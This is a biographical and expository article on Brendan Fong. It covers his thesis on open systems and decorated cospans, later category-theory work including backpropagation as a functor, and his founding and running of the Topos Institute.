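# Brendan Fong: From an Oxford Doctorate to Chief Executive of the Topos Institute

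## Education and the Oxford thesis on open systems

Brendan Fong is a mathematician who works on applied category theory, which uses an abstract mathematics of structure and composition to describe systems such as circuits, databases and epidemics. He co-founded the Topos Institute, a non-profit research organisation, with the mathematician David Spivak, and is its chief executive. His main mathematical contribution is a method for describing systems that connect to other systems, which he developed in his 2016 Oxford doctoral thesis. He also co-wrote a textbook, *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory*, according to the Topos Institute's page *Brendan Fong*.

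Fong took a joint undergraduate degree at the National University of Singapore and the Australian National University, then studied with the mathematical physicist John Baez before going to Oxford, according to Mozilla's profile *Advancing the future of the internet by making math more inclusive*. Baez ran the Azimuth Project, an online collaboration on environmental problems. In a footnote to a 2025 interview with the newsletter FreakTakes, Fong wrote that climate change, through Azimuth, first made him want to do graduate work.

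Baez's interest in networks of every kind linked the climate to circuit diagrams. He began thinking about networks in 2010, and around 2012 he asked Fong to build a category out of electrical circuits, as Baez, Courser and Vasilakopoulou (2022) recount in slides for a conference talk. The thesis grew out of that request.

Fong's doctorate (a DPhil) was in computer science, at Hertford College, Oxford. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *The Algebra of Open and Interconnected Systems* (Fong, 2016), he names three supervisors: Baez, Bob Coecke and Robert Ghrist. He did the work at Oxford, at the Centre for Quantum Technologies in Singapore and at the University of Pennsylvania. The four chapters of theory are his own, while the two long chapters of applications are joint work, and he explains in the front matter who wrote what.

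### Circuits as arrows

Fong starts by offering one reason why mathematics has been much less useful in biology than in physics. Physicists can often study a particle in isolation, but a heart functions as part of a body and an ant as part of a colony. An open system is a system with terminals or boundaries through which it can be connected to other systems. A resistor with a free wire at each end is about the simplest example.

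A category consists of objects, arrows (morphisms) between them, and a rule for joining arrows end to end, so that an arrow from X to Y and another from Y to Z give an arrow from X to Z. When three arrows are joined in a chain, the result must not depend on which pair is joined first. Every object must also have an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow joined to it unchanged. "Categories are ways of organizing logical structures," Fong told Quanta Magazine for *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place* (2026).

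Fong treats open systems as the arrows of a category, whereas in many categories the things under study are the objects. For circuits, an object is a set of terminals, an arrow from X to Y is a circuit with inputs X and outputs Y, and joining two arrows means wiring the outputs of one circuit to the inputs of the next.

He needs two such categories, one containing diagrams and the other containing behaviours. The behaviour of a system is the set of all measurements that it permits at its terminals. For a 2-ohm resistor with potentials V1 and V2 at its ends and a current I through it, the behaviour is every combination for which V1 − V2 = 2I. (Fong counts the current in the opposite direction, which only flips a sign.) On this view, Ohm's law determines which conceivable measurements are possible.

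A functor, a map between categories that respects the joining of arrows, takes each diagram in one category to its behaviour in the other. This functor's existence is a precise form of compositionality, the property that a whole can be understood from its parts and how they are joined.

### Gluing two resistors

A 2-ohm resistor and a 3-ohm resistor soldered end to end act as a single 5-ohm resistor, as taught in school physics. This familiar example is a good test of Fong's machinery because each part of the machinery has a visible effect on it.

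A cospan is a pair of maps into the same set, X → N ← Y. When a cospan represents a circuit, N is the set of connection points, the map from X marks the inputs, and the map from Y marks the outputs. Fong makes this a decorated cospan by adding data that describes what lies between the points. For a circuit, this decoration is a graph on N whose edges carry resistances.

For the 2-ohm resistor, N has two points, 1 and 2. The input map picks out point 1, the output map picks out point 2, and the decoration is a single edge between them labeled 2. The 3-ohm resistor has points 2′ and 3, with an edge labeled 3 between them. Its input set is Y, the one-element output set of the first resistor, so the two can be joined.

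Joining them starts with placing the diagrams side by side, which gives four points and two unconnected edges. Any two points that come from the same element of Y then merge, and the edges stay attached to their endpoints. Here points 2 and 2′ merge, giving a three-point network with 2 ohms between points 1 and 2 and 3 ohms between points 2 and 3. Category theorists call this gluing of sets a pushout. It merges only what the shared terminals require.

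Graphs have no composition rule of their own, but Fong observed that the gluing map supplies one. The same method works for many other decorations. It requires a functor F that assigns to each set N its possible decorations, written F(N), and carries decorations along maps between sets. F must also have a rule for combining a decoration on N and a decoration on M into one on the two sets side by side. Fong proves that, given such an F (called a lax monoidal functor), decorated cospans form a category. A pushout determines its points only up to relabelling, so each arrow in this category is a class of decorated cospans that differ only in the names of their points, a detail that later caused trouble.

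The behaviour of the 2-ohm resistor is the relation V1 − V2 = 2I, and that of the 3-ohm resistor is V2 − V3 = 3I. Composing the two relations keeps every pair of end states for which some middle state satisfies both. Adding the equations gives V1 − V3 = 5I. If V1 is 10 volts and V3 is 0, the current is 2 amperes and the midpoint is at 6 volts.

One could also start from the joined diagram and ask what the three-point network does as a whole. Fong and Baez answer that question through energy. Half the power that the network dissipates is

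P = ½ [(V1 − V2)²/2 + (V2 − V3)²/3].

The potential at the midpoint takes the value that minimises P. This is equivalent to Kirchhoff's current law, by which as much current flows into the midpoint as out of it. Minimising gives V2 = (3V1 + 2V3)/5, and substituting this into P gives ½ (V1 − V3)²/5, the expression for a single resistor of 5 ohms.

Joining two circuit diagrams and then calculating the behaviour of the whole gives the same result as calculating the behaviour of each and composing the two relations. One can check this by hand for two resistors. Because the map from diagrams to behaviour is a functor, the same holds for every circuit of this kind, so an engineer can analyse a large network piece by piece.

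### What a corelation throws away

Two 1-ohm resistors in series behave like one 2-ohm resistor, though the diagrams differ. Someone drawing circuits wants to distinguish them, but for someone who cares only about the terminals, cospans keep more information than necessary. For example, point 2 is still in the network after the gluing, although it is no longer an input or an output. Such points accumulate over a long chain of joins.

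Fong's remedy is the corelation. In the basic case this is a cospan in which every point of N is an input or an output. To compose two corelations, glue as before and then discard every point that neither end reaches. The three-point network shrinks to points 1 and 3. (The general definition uses a factorisation system, a rule for splitting every arrow into two parts; the corelation keeps one part and drops the other.)

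Dropping point 2 is harder when the points carry a decoration. If the decoration is a graph, both edges lose an end, and there is no sensible way to restrict the graph to the remaining points. If the decoration is instead a behaviour, the set of all potentials and net currents that the resistors allow at the three points, then point 2 can be dropped by keeping only the states in which no net current enters or leaves there and discarding V2. This gives V1 − V3 = 5I on points 1 and 3, as before.

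A decorated corelation is a variant of the decorated cospan that keeps only what can be detected at the boundary. The construction requires more of F, which must carry decorations backwards along the discarded part as well as forwards along the gluing. Fong proves that when F can do both, there is a functor from the decorated cospans to the decorated corelations. He calls this kind of functor black boxing, as if the circuit were put in an opaque box with only its terminals sticking out.

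### Wires that branch

Joining arrows end to end describes resistors in series, but real circuits branch. Fong argues that the right setting for such circuits is a hypergraph category, whose arrows can be drawn as network diagrams with wires that split, merge, start and end freely.

A hypergraph category is a symmetric monoidal category, meaning one in which arrows can also sit side by side and wires can cross, with four chosen arrows for every object. One merges two wires into one, one splits a wire in two, one starts a wire and one ends it. These arrows obey the laws of a special commutative Frobenius monoid. For instance, splitting a wire and merging it again is the same as leaving it alone. Together the laws imply the spider theorem, which states that two diagrams built only from such wiring are equal exactly when they connect the same inputs to the same outputs.

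| In a network | In a hypergraph category | With the two resistors |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals | Object | The one-element set Y at the joint |
| Diagram | Arrow | The 2-ohm resistor |
| Connection in series | Joining of arrows | 2 ohms followed by 3 ohms |
| Placement side by side | Monoidal product | Both resistors on the bench, not yet connected |
| Branching | The four chosen arrows | An extra wire at the midpoint, to measure V2 |

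Aurelio Carboni and Robert Walters had defined the concept decades before Fong's thesis, under the name "well-supported compact closed category", and others had since rediscovered it, once as the "dungeon category". The thesis adds a method for constructing such categories and a proof of how general the method is.

Decorated cospans give a hypergraph category, provided that F also respects the swapping of two sets laid side by side, but not every hypergraph category arises this way. Fong shows this by counting systems with no terminals. A decorated cospan category has one such system for every decoration on every set, up to relabelling, because points need not be marked as inputs or outputs. But finite sets and the equivalence relations between them form a hypergraph category with exactly one such system. Fong proves that a decorated cospan category with only one must be trivial, with a single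 object, so decorated cospans cannot produce the category of equivalence relations.

Every hypergraph category arises from decorated corelations, as does every functor between hypergraph categories that preserves the wiring. The proof bends the inputs of an arrow from X to Y around until all its terminals are outputs, then uses the bent arrow as the decoration, leaving no further information in the underlying corelation. Because the decoration simply contains the original arrow, the theorem is less of a recipe than it first sounds. Fong returned to the subject with Spivak in a later paper, "Hypergraph Categories".

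### Circuits and control systems

The chapter with Baez extends the resistor calculation to passive linear networks, which also contain inductors and capacitors. These components depend on rates of change. For example, the voltage across an inductor is proportional to how fast the current changes. The Laplace transform converts such rates into multiplication by a variable s, so an inductor of inductance L obeys V = sL·I and a capacitor of capacitance C obeys V = I/(sC). Both equations have the same form as Ohm's law. Fong and Baez replace the real numbers with fractions of polynomials in s, and the earlier argument still works with impedance in place of resistance.

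Their main theorem there is that the black box functor exists and preserves the hypergraph structure. It sends each circuit to a Lagrangian relation, a special kind of linear relation between the potentials and currents at the inputs and those at the outputs. In proving this, they show that Kirchhoff's laws, power minimisation and the algebra of ideal wires all amount to one rule for composing circuits.

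The other application came out of a weekly seminar in Southampton in the spring of 2015 with Paolo Rapisarda, who compared the results with classical control theory, and Paweł Sobociński, an expert on signal flow graphs. Fong supplied the corelation formalism and the first draft. The work concerns linear time-invariant systems in discrete time, roughly those whose response is proportional to the input and does not depend on when the input arrives. Engineers draw these systems as signal flow diagrams. The three give a complete set of rules for rewriting the diagrams, meaning that two diagrams describe the same system exactly when the rules turn one into the other.

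From this they derive a new test for controllability, the ability to steer a system from one permitted course to another, and a method for analysing controllability in systems made of connected parts. Corelations matter here because only they give the right generalisation for systems that are not controllable, although linear relations between ordinary vector spaces can be built as either relations or corelations with the same result.

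Baez and his student Blake Pollard were early users of decorated cospans, which they applied to open networks of chemical reactions. *Azimuth Project News* (2023) briefly describes this work.

### The flaw and its repair

The main theorem on decorated cospans is correct, but graphs, the example that motivated it, do not properly satisfy its conditions. Kenny Courser, another student of Baez, laid out the problems in a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Riverside, *Open Systems* (2020). Baez (2020) explained them for a wider audience in the second part of a blog series also called *Open Systems*, and accepted "a hefty helping of blame" as Fong's adviser at the time.

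A graph on N consists of a set E of edges, with maps that give each edge its two ends. Suppose two people draw the 2-ohm resistor, and one calls its edge *a* while the other calls it *b*. A theory of circuits should treat the two drawings as the same circuit. Fong's definition allows renaming points but not edges, so the drawings count as different circuits and the category has too many arrows.

An anonymous referee of a related paper by Christina Vasilakopoulou and Joe Moeller then found a more serious problem. When three diagrams are placed side by side, their combined edges form either (E + E′) + E″ or E + (E′ + E″), depending on which two are combined first. These sets match element for element, but the theorem requires them to be equal. Choosing a special version of the finite sets makes them equal, but Courser found that no such choice makes E + E′ equal to E′ + E. The theorem therefore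 yields only a category of open graphs in which wires cannot properly cross, and a hypergraph category requires crossings.

Fong and Baez noticed at the start that the graphs on a given set are too numerous to form a set, and they used a standard workaround. Baez later wrote that they should have taken this as a warning.

The thesis's central application needed repair, because the black box functor starts from a category of circuits that uses graphs as decorations. The 5-ohm answer still holds, since it does not depend on how the edges are named. The decorations by behaviour are also unaffected, because two subspaces of the same vector space are either equal or not.

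One repair, by Baez and Courser, is the structured cospan, which glues graphs instead of sets of points. The ends are still sets of terminals, but a functor L turns each into a graph with no edges. The system in the middle is also a graph, G, so the cospan is L(X) → G ← L(Y). For the resistors, a single pushout glues both the points and the edges, and renaming an edge becomes as harmless as renaming a point.

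The other repair, by Courser and Vasilakopoulou, keeps decorations but makes F(N) a category instead of a set. Both drawings of the 2-ohm resistor belong to this category, and an arrow between them records that they match, so they no longer have to be equal. Both repairs lead to double categories, which have one kind of arrow for open systems, another for maps between sets of terminals, and squares that compare open systems.

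Baez, Courser and Vasilakopoulou (2021) proved in *Structured versus Decorated Cospans* that the two constructions are the same under certain conditions. In *Structured and Decorated Cospans from the Viewpoint of Double Category Theory*, Patterson (2023), working at the Topos Institute, gave simpler proofs and a new construction of decorated cospans. No one in the group had known that José Fiadeiro and Vincent Schmitt had already described structured cospans in 2007, as Baez (2025) acknowledges in *Double Categories of Open Systems*.

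By the time of that overview, structured cospans were easier to use and more common in software, including programs for public-health modelling. Fong's decorated corelations still had a separate use. Baez (2020), in the first part of *Open Systems*, mentions that Fong and Maru Sarazola used them to rebuild, in a more general way, a black box functor for chemical reactions that Baez and Pollard had built by hand.

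The original decorated cospans also remained in use. When the decorations on each set form a set, with no edges to rename, Baez notes that the theory becomes much simpler and is the one Fong first wrote down. The leading example is open dynamical systems, where the decoration is a system of differential equations. These seem impossible to translate into structured cospans, though in 2025 nobody had a rigorous proof, and Baez listed the exact conditions for translating between decorated and structured cospans as an open problem.

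## Postdoctoral work at Penn and MIT with David Spivak

Fong was due to start at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in September 2016, according to his Oxford web page. His host there was probably Robert Ghrist, one of his three thesis supervisors. Ghrist has been at Penn since 2008 and is a professor of mathematics and of electrical and systems engineering, according to SNF Paideia's *Robert Ghrist*. The Topos Institute says Fong's postdoctoral work was in systems engineering and mathematics.

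Fong was at Penn when he and Fabio Zanasi, of University College London, wrote *A Universal Construction for (Co)Relations* (2017). He had moved to MIT by September 2018, when they published the extended version, *Universal Constructions for (Co)Relations*. At MIT he worked with David Spivak, with whom he later founded the Topos Institute.

The work with Zanasi continues the thesis. Anyone who draws circuits as diagrams wants a complete set of rules for rewriting them, but such a set is hard to find all at once. Other researchers had built one for linear relations by merging two simpler sets, one for relations described by a basis and one for relations described by a system of equations. The same method fails for ordinary relations between finite sets, where it makes all diagrams equal. Fong and Zanasi explain why and give conditions under which the method works, for corelations as well as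 relations.

Spivak had come to applied category theory through databases. He received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2007 and went on to the University of Oregon. In the acknowledgements of *Category theory for scientists (Old version)* (2013), he recalls "naively knocking on doors" in the computer science department there, where Paea LePendu first taught him about databases. He then spent a decade as a researcher at MIT, according to Topos Institute's *David Spivak*.

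A database fits the definition of a category well. Each table is an object, and each column that points to another table is an arrow. If every employee belongs to a department and every department has a secretary, joining the two arrows links each employee to their department's secretary. The data are a functor that assigns each table its set of rows. A functor between two database designs can be used to move data from one to the other, which is useful when two organisations have recorded the same things differently. Fong told Quanta Magazine that Spivak hates miscommunication more than anything else in the world.

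### Hypergraph categories without inputs and outputs

Fong and Spivak had been using essentially the same structure in different notations. In his thesis, Fong built network diagrams piece by piece, from arrows that split, merge, start and end wires. But many different constructions give the same network, and one needs the laws of a hypergraph category to tell when they do. In his database work, Spivak instead recorded the whole pattern of connections at once. In *Hypergraph Categories* (2018), Fong and Spivak worked out exactly how the two approaches correspond.

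The two resistors from the thesis can illustrate Spivak's notation. Each resistor is a box with two ports, labelled 1 and 2 on the first and 2′ and 3 on the second. Both boxes sit inside a larger box, which has two outer ports. The wires meet at three nodes, on the left, in the middle and on the right. One function sends port 1 to the left node, ports 2 and 2′ to the middle node and port 3 to the right node. Another sends the two outer ports to the left and right nodes. This pair of functions is a cospan, and it describes the wiring completely. To measure the potential at the midpoint, an engineer adds a third outer port and sends it to the middle node.

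A cospan-algebra is a rule for filling in such patterns. It starts with a set of labels for the types of wire. It assigns to each list of ports a set of possible contents for a box with those ports, and to each wiring pattern a function from the contents of the inner boxes to the contents of the outer one. If the contents are electrical behaviours, the pattern above combines a 2-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor into a 5-ohm resistor. When boxes are nested three deep, working outwards one layer at a time must give the same answer as removing the middle layer first. In the language of the thesis, a cospan-algebra is a lax monoidal functor from labelled cospans to sets that also respects swapping things laid side by side.

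The main theorem is that hypergraph categories and cospan-algebras are the same thing, provided that every object of the hypergraph category can be written as a list of basic wire types in exactly one way. This condition is mild, since Fong and Spivak also prove that every hypergraph category is equivalent to one that meets it.

The new theorem turns the wire-bending trick from Fong's thesis into a definition. Wires in a hypergraph category can bend freely, so the division into inputs and outputs carries no information, and a cospan-algebra omits it. The theorem also replaces a definition that Fong and Spivak call "so involved and ornate as to be difficult to find in the literature". They suggest that this definition may be part of the reason people have rediscovered the concept at least five times.

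Mathematicians often compare two functors using a natural transformation, a family of arrows from the results of one to the results of the other. The theorem matches hypergraph categories and the functors between them with their counterparts among cospan-algebras, but the natural transformations between those functors are lost.

The paper appeared in the *Journal of Pure and Applied Algebra* in 2019. *From Copying to Corelations via Ancestry Partitions* (2025) cites it, along with Fong's thesis and his original paper on decorated cospans.

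### Backpropagation as a functor

Fong and Spivak wrote *Backprop as Functor* (2017) with Rémy Tuyéras, who was also at MIT. The paper is about supervised learning, in which a program adjusts numbers called parameters until its outputs match a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Backpropagation finds those directions efficiently in a neural network by working backwards from the output. Engineers had long used both. The three wanted to know what structure made backpropagation work, and whether it extended beyond neural networks.

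They began with two learning algorithms in a row, one for functions from A to B and the other for functions from B to C. These are easy to run in sequence, because the output of the first is the input of the second, but harder to train together. An example for the whole chain consists of an input in A and a correct answer in C. The second algorithm can train on this, since it gets an input from the first and a correct answer from the example. The first has an input, but the example doesn't include the value in B that it should have produced.

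They solved this by requiring every algorithm to supply that missing value to the one before it. A learner from A to B consists of a set P of parameters and three functions, which they call implementation, update and request. The table shows the values of these functions for f(p, a) = pa, with error ½(pa − b)² and step size 0.1. The current parameter p is 2, the input a is 3 and the correct answer b is 5.

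| Function | What it computes | Formula here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The output for the current parameter | pa | 6 |
| Update | The new parameter | p − 0.1 · a(pa − b) | 1.7 |
| Request | The value to pass back | a − p(pa − b) | 1 |

With the new parameter the output is 1.7 × 3 = 5.1, much closer to 5.

We can put a second multiplier in front of this one, with parameter 3 and input 1, so that it outputs the 3 that the original learner takes as input. The original learner updates its parameter to 1.7 as before and passes back the value 1. The second multiplier uses this 1 as the target for its own output, which was 3, so its parameter moves to 3 − 0.1 · 1 · (3 − 1) = 2.8.

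One can also apply gradient descent to the whole chain without dividing it into two learners. The output is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, which is 1 too high. The output rises by 2 per unit increase in the front parameter, so that parameter moves to 3 − 0.1 · 1 · 2 = 2.8. It rises by 3 per unit increase in the other parameter, which moves to 2 − 0.1 · 1 · 3 = 1.7. Both methods give the same parameters, and the new chain outputs 2.8 × 1.7 = 4.76.

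They agree because the gradient can be recovered from the request. The error at the end changes at a rate of 2 with respect to the middle value, which is currently 3. The learner at the back subtracts 2 from 3 and sends the result, 1, as its request. The learner in front subtracts this request from its output of 3 to recover the 2, then multiplies it by its own rate of change. Together, the two learners carry out the chain rule of calculus, though each has access only to its own function.

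It helps to think of the request as a corrected input that would reduce the error, as Fong and colleagues describe it, but it does not always do so. In the table, an input of 1 would give an output of 2, which is further from 5 than the original output of 6. The correction overshoots because the request function does not multiply it by the step size. This does not affect training, because the learner in front uses the requested value only to recover the gradient.

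The main theorem generalizes this agreement. Differentiable functions with adjustable parameters form one category, and learners form another. For a fixed step size and a suitable error function, gradient descent is a functor from the first category to the second. Training a large function therefore gives the same updates as turning its parts into learners and connecting them. This holds for parts placed side by side as well as in sequence, and for any differentiable function, not just those in neural networks.

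"Suitable" means that every gradient must correspond to exactly one requested value, as it does for squared error. Cross entropy, a common alternative, does not meet this condition because its derivative does not exist when an output is exactly 0 or 1. In practice outputs stay strictly between 0 and 1, where Fong and colleagues show that the request function still makes sense. They left the general theorem for such cases to future work.

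They also had to decide when two learners are the same. Chaining three learners gives parameters in either (P × Q) × N or P × (Q × N), and these sets are not equal, though their elements correspond one to one. Mismatches of this kind later caused trouble for graphs as decorations. The definition of a learner avoids this problem by counting two learners as the same if renaming the parameters turns one into the other.

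Splitting a wire between learners copies a number, and merging two wires adds their numbers. Splitting and then merging therefore doubles the number, whereas in a hypergraph category, as in a circuit, it would change nothing. With squared error, every neuron can be built from this copying and adding, together with three small learners: one that multiplies by a weight, one that supplies a constant and one that applies a fixed curve. Copying also explains weight tying, in which several parts of a network share one parameter. A split wire carries the parameter to each part, and the requests that come back determine a single update. Image networks use weight tying to look for the same shape in different places.

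The paper contains no experiments and does not show that a network designed this way would perform better or be safer. Its definition of a learner allows updates that make the output worse, and does not require the learner to approach the right function after enough examples. Fong and colleagues hoped that a comparison with lenses might help with this. In database theory, a lens is a pair of functions for reading part of a database and writing changes back to it, and researchers had already worked out what makes a lens well behaved. In their closing remarks they state, without a proof, that lenses are learners without parameters and that learners are a special case of open games, a compositional description of players who respond to one another. Fong and Michael Johnson took up the first connection in "Lenses and Learners" in 2019, and Jules Hedges took up the second the same year.

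### A textbook for readers without the prerequisites

In *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, Fong and Spivak (2018) set out to teach applied category theory to almost anyone interested in it. In the preface, they imagine readers such as a high school student who has not studied calculus, a machine-learning researcher, a pure mathematician, and a retired programmer who has found the usual books impenetrable. They also wrote it because much of the field starts from monoidal categories, in which arrows can be placed side by side, and in 2018 there was almost no introductory material on these outside books aimed at physics.

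Each of the seven chapters pairs a practical topic with a piece of mathematics. Categories and functors first appear in the third chapter, which introduces them through databases. The fifth covers signal flow graphs, and the sixth electrical circuits, with hypergraph categories and decorated cospans, so a good part of Fong's thesis reappears there in gentler form. The last chapter opens with the question of how to prove that a machine is safe and ends with safety proofs in a logic of time. Every chapter starts easy and gets harder, so a reader who is lost by the end of one can start again with the next. There are about 240 exercises, with solutions.

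The opening example needs no category theory. It uses three points, which could be sites on a power grid or people who might infect one another. In one system only the first and second points are connected, and in another only the second and third are. An observer who checks each system finds that the first point is not connected to the third. But when the two systems are combined, the first point connects to the third through the second, so the observer's two correct answers were not enough to predict the answer for the whole. Fong and Spivak call such surprises generative effects. The black box functor of Fong's thesis describes the opposite case, in which observations of the parts determine the observation of the whole.

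At the end of the preface, Fong and Spivak hope, "perhaps naively", that category theory can help people work together on large problems. They ask readers to use the book for something they would call good, and one of their suggestions is to invite someone from an under-represented minority to join a study group.

Baez ran a free online course on the draft, and its participants gave a lot of feedback. Cambridge University Press published the book as *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory* in 2019, and Fong and Spivak kept the earlier version free to download. They also taught the material at MIT, which offers the lectures free online through OpenCourseWare, as Topos Institute's *Case Study* mentions. Nelson Niu, whom Fong and Spivak thank in the preface for comments, was an MIT undergraduate when they introduced him to the subject. He later became a postdoctoral researcher at their institute,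 according to Topos Institute's *Nelson Niu*.

In an early response, Tai-Danae Bradley called the book "delightful and insightful" in her introductory notes *What is Applied Category Theory?* (2018) and stressed that it assumes no category theory. Bradley was already enthusiastic about the field, but reviews also reached readers outside it. Spivak lists one by the Mathematical Association of America and another in the journal *Acta Crystallographica*.

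### The 2018 conference and *Compositionality*

Bradley's notes appeared in the year of the first Applied Category Theory conference, held at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Fong organised it with Baez, Coecke, Aleks Kissinger, Martha Lewis and one other colleague. Participants in the accompanying school joined research groups. Sobociński, who had worked with Fong on control systems in Southampton, led a group on Jan Willems's account of dynamical systems in terms of their behaviour, a theory close to Fong's thesis.

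Fong is also a founding executive editor of *Compositionality*, a peer-reviewed, open-access journal. It publishes work on compositional ideas from any part of science or mathematics, especially ideas that began in category theory. This gave the subject its own journal, where researchers could publish papers on circuits or linguistics without presenting them as pure mathematics or engineering.

The conference became an annual event. In *Theory of Everything*, an article for the French magazine *Epsiloon*, Laurens places the ninth in Estonia, which would be in 2026 counting from Leiden. According to Quanta Magazine, more than 100 mathematicians have taken up applied category theory since Baez called for a "green" mathematics in 2011. Acceptance outside the field has been slower. Amar Hadzihasanovic, of Tallinn University of Technology, told the magazine that when category theorists offer people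 a better-founded version of a model they already have, those people ask how long it will take.

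## Founding and running the Topos Institute

Fong and Spivak spent ten months working out what their institute should do and finding people to support it. They incorporated it in October 2019, according to the Topos Institute's *Spring 2021 Report* (2021). The US Internal Revenue Service exempted it from income tax, effective 9 October. Ilyas Khan, the founder of Cambridge Quantum Computing, chaired the first board. The other members were Spivak and Ed Kmett, a well-known developer of the Haskell programming language who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fong was chief executive but did not sit on the board.

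For more than a year the institute existed mostly on paper. It paid no salaries in its first financial year, which ended in September 2020, according to ProPublica's *Topos Institute*, a page compiled from tax filings. Fong and Spivak left MIT around the end of 2020, and the institute's official first day was in January 2021, as Fong (2021) notes in *Welcome to the Topos Blog*. When he wrote that post in June, offices in Berkeley and Oxford were just opening.

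Fong had spent a decade learning to be a research mathematician. In *Topos in 2021* (2021), a collection of year-end notes by the Topos Institute's staff, he writes that he then had to learn health insurance law, how to charge overheads to government contracts, how to furnish an office cheaply and how to interview people. Tish Tanski, who had decades of experience starting and running non-profit research institutions, worked with him and Spivak to build the administration.

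In its first report, the institute said it had raised $1.6 million. Grants and contracts seem to have supplied $947,260, foundations $608,574, corporations $47,300 and individuals $19,630, for a total of $1,622,764. Fong and Spivak were among the individual donors. The tax filings show only $1.19 million in revenue for the two years to September 2021, probably because the institute counted multi-year grants in full in its report as soon as it won them. The institute also reported hiring six "PhD researchers", who seem to include both founders and a doctoral student.

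### Contracts and gifts

Fong described how he wants the institute to work in an interview with Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of research organisations. The interview, *A Category Theory-Inspired BBN*, appeared in FreakTakes on 28 February 2025, according to the Topos Institute's *Media coverage*. BBN is Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a contractor on the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. Gilliam uses the name for groups that do frontier research and also deliver working technology to a client.

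Fong complains that universities reward the wrong things for this kind of work. Postdoctoral posts, tenure and prizes go to individuals, and academics have little incentive to maintain software for years or look after its users. Departments also tend to want breadth, so they seldom hire several people who would work closely together. Fong said founding Topos was the only way he and his colleagues could collaborate every day with the top people in their field. The institute still publishes papers, but he does not want anyone to judge it by them.

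Gilliam made most of the case against a start-up, and Fong agreed. Investors usually want a market of a billion dollars or more, and they prefer engineering problems that a company can mostly solve within a couple of years. Topos wants to work on problems where the science itself might fail, and to produce public goods. But Gilliam pointed out that the institute is constrained too, because it depends on what agencies such as DARPA, which funds research for the US military, are willing to pay for.

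A contract typically starts with a programme manager who has come to know the institute through its papers and conversation. The manager asks for a proof of concept in some field, such as epidemiology or systems biology. The staff study the field, often with specialists, and write software for it on top of core libraries that they maintain. Fong values these contracts both for the money and because clients with pressing problems keep the mathematicians from doing research for its own sake. When Gilliam asked what he would do with $50 million over seven years, Fong said it was too early for that much. He said he would like about $10 million for the modelling software and would keep looking for contracts.

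Fong also worries about the opposite danger, that a client's needs might stop the staff from pursuing a promising new idea. Some collaborations with scientists struggled because the scientists wanted to tune the work too closely to their own field. Undirected gifts give the staff more freedom, and he said they had made up about a third of the institute's funding. He thanked two early donors in particular, the technology entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb.

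Contracts can fund much of the same work as gifts. By Fong's rough estimate, at least half the money from the early DARPA contracts paid for work that the institute would have pursued anyway with an undirected grant from the National Science Foundation. He wants to bring that share as close to 100 percent as possible. The institute had held only ten contracts, and Fong thought it too soon to turn their lessons into fixed procedures.

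The tax filings show how the institute grew under this arrangement:

| Year to September | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $256,371 | $89,299 |
| 2021 | $938,060 | $671,858 |
| 2022 | $1,449,330 | $1,131,868 |
| 2023 | $1,973,631 | $1,700,639 |
| 2024 | $1,830,535 | $1,901,519 |

The institute ran its first deficit, of $70,984, in the last of these years. It had net assets of $954,745 left, enough for about six months at that rate of spending. It employed 19 people during 2023, according to its *FY24 Form 990*. The filings list 97 percent of its 2024 revenue as "contributions", which is consistent with Fong's estimate of a third because American tax forms also count government grants as contributions.

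### Two strategic plans

Fong introduced the plan for 2021 to 2024 in the Topos Institute's *So, what's the plan?* (2022), after six months of interviews and redrafting. He started from the premise that powerful technologies rest on deep mathematical understanding. He argued that people increasingly depend on connected systems such as the internet, AI infrastructure and the climate, so they need a mathematics of how parts interact and form wholes. The institute would develop that mathematics, turn it into software that the public can use, and study the effects on society as it went. It set four equally weighted goals, in fundamental research, societal impact, ethical action and institutional strength.

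The *Topos Strategic Plan* for 2025 to 2028 keeps this outline but replaces the four goals with four "pillars". It puts more emphasis on groups of people reasoning together. In 2022 Fong wrote of "integrated cognition" and named safe AI and coordination on climate change as problems the tools might help solve. The later plan refers instead to "collective sense-making" and gives public health and scientific research as examples of fields in which to prove the tools. Climate change and risks from emerging technologies remain on a longer list of concerns.

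Much of the later plan consists of intentions that would be hard to check, such as being "a leading voice" on technology for public benefit. Its commitments on software are firmer: people must be able to use the tools without advanced mathematics, control their own data and extend the programs, and the institute rules out making money by locking users in or targeting them with advertisements. The institute also aimed to have a hundred people using one of its tools at least once a week as an essential part of their work by mid-2026, a target that outsiders could test.

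The plan also calls for earned income alongside gifts and grants. The institute earned $32,865 from programme services in the year to September 2024, less than 2 percent of its revenue. Three years earlier, it earned $239,000 from them.

### Who runs it

As chief executive, Fong oversees coordination and strategic planning, according to the Topos Institute. In August 2022 the institute began to consider appointing a separate director of research, and Fong announced Shaowei Lin's appointment in *Welcoming our new Director of Research, Shaowei Lin* (2023). Lin had been an assistant professor in Singapore and head of AI at a start-up. Spivak, who had been chief scientist, became senior scientist and institute fellow, which gave him more time for his own research under a new $1.8 million grant from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. He stayed on the leadership team and continued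 to seek support for the institute. Lin has since left, and the institute lists him among its alumni.

Wesley Phoa and Blake Borgeson had joined the American board by 2024, bringing it to five voting members. Fong was apparently still not one of them. According to the first report and the Topos Institute's *Team* page, all five have been donors to the institute at some point. This is common among American non-profits, but it means the people who oversee Fong's work have also helped pay for it.

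Fong sits on the board of Topos Research UK, which was incorporated in 2024. He became a trustee on 13 February 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees TOPOS RESEARCH UK*. The organisation joined the register of charities in January 2026, according to Open Charities' *TOPOS RESEARCH UK*. It is legally independent of the American institute, according to the Topos Institute's *Legal information*, though a job advertisement calls the American institute its parent. Khan chairs both boards.

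In the interview with Gilliam, the British expansion still seemed to depend partly on finding the right person to run its operations. By September the UK arm had six staff, annual revenue of £500,000 and two large grants, one of £600,000 for a year and one of £1.2 million for two and a quarter years. These figures come from the Topos Institute's *Director of UK Operations* (2025), an advertisement for its first senior operations post. The director would report to the trustees and work with Fong day to day. In October and November 2026 the institute was advertising for a postdoctoral researcher and software engineers in Oxford, and for a type theorist in Berkeley. Fong was still chief executive and a UK trustee that November.

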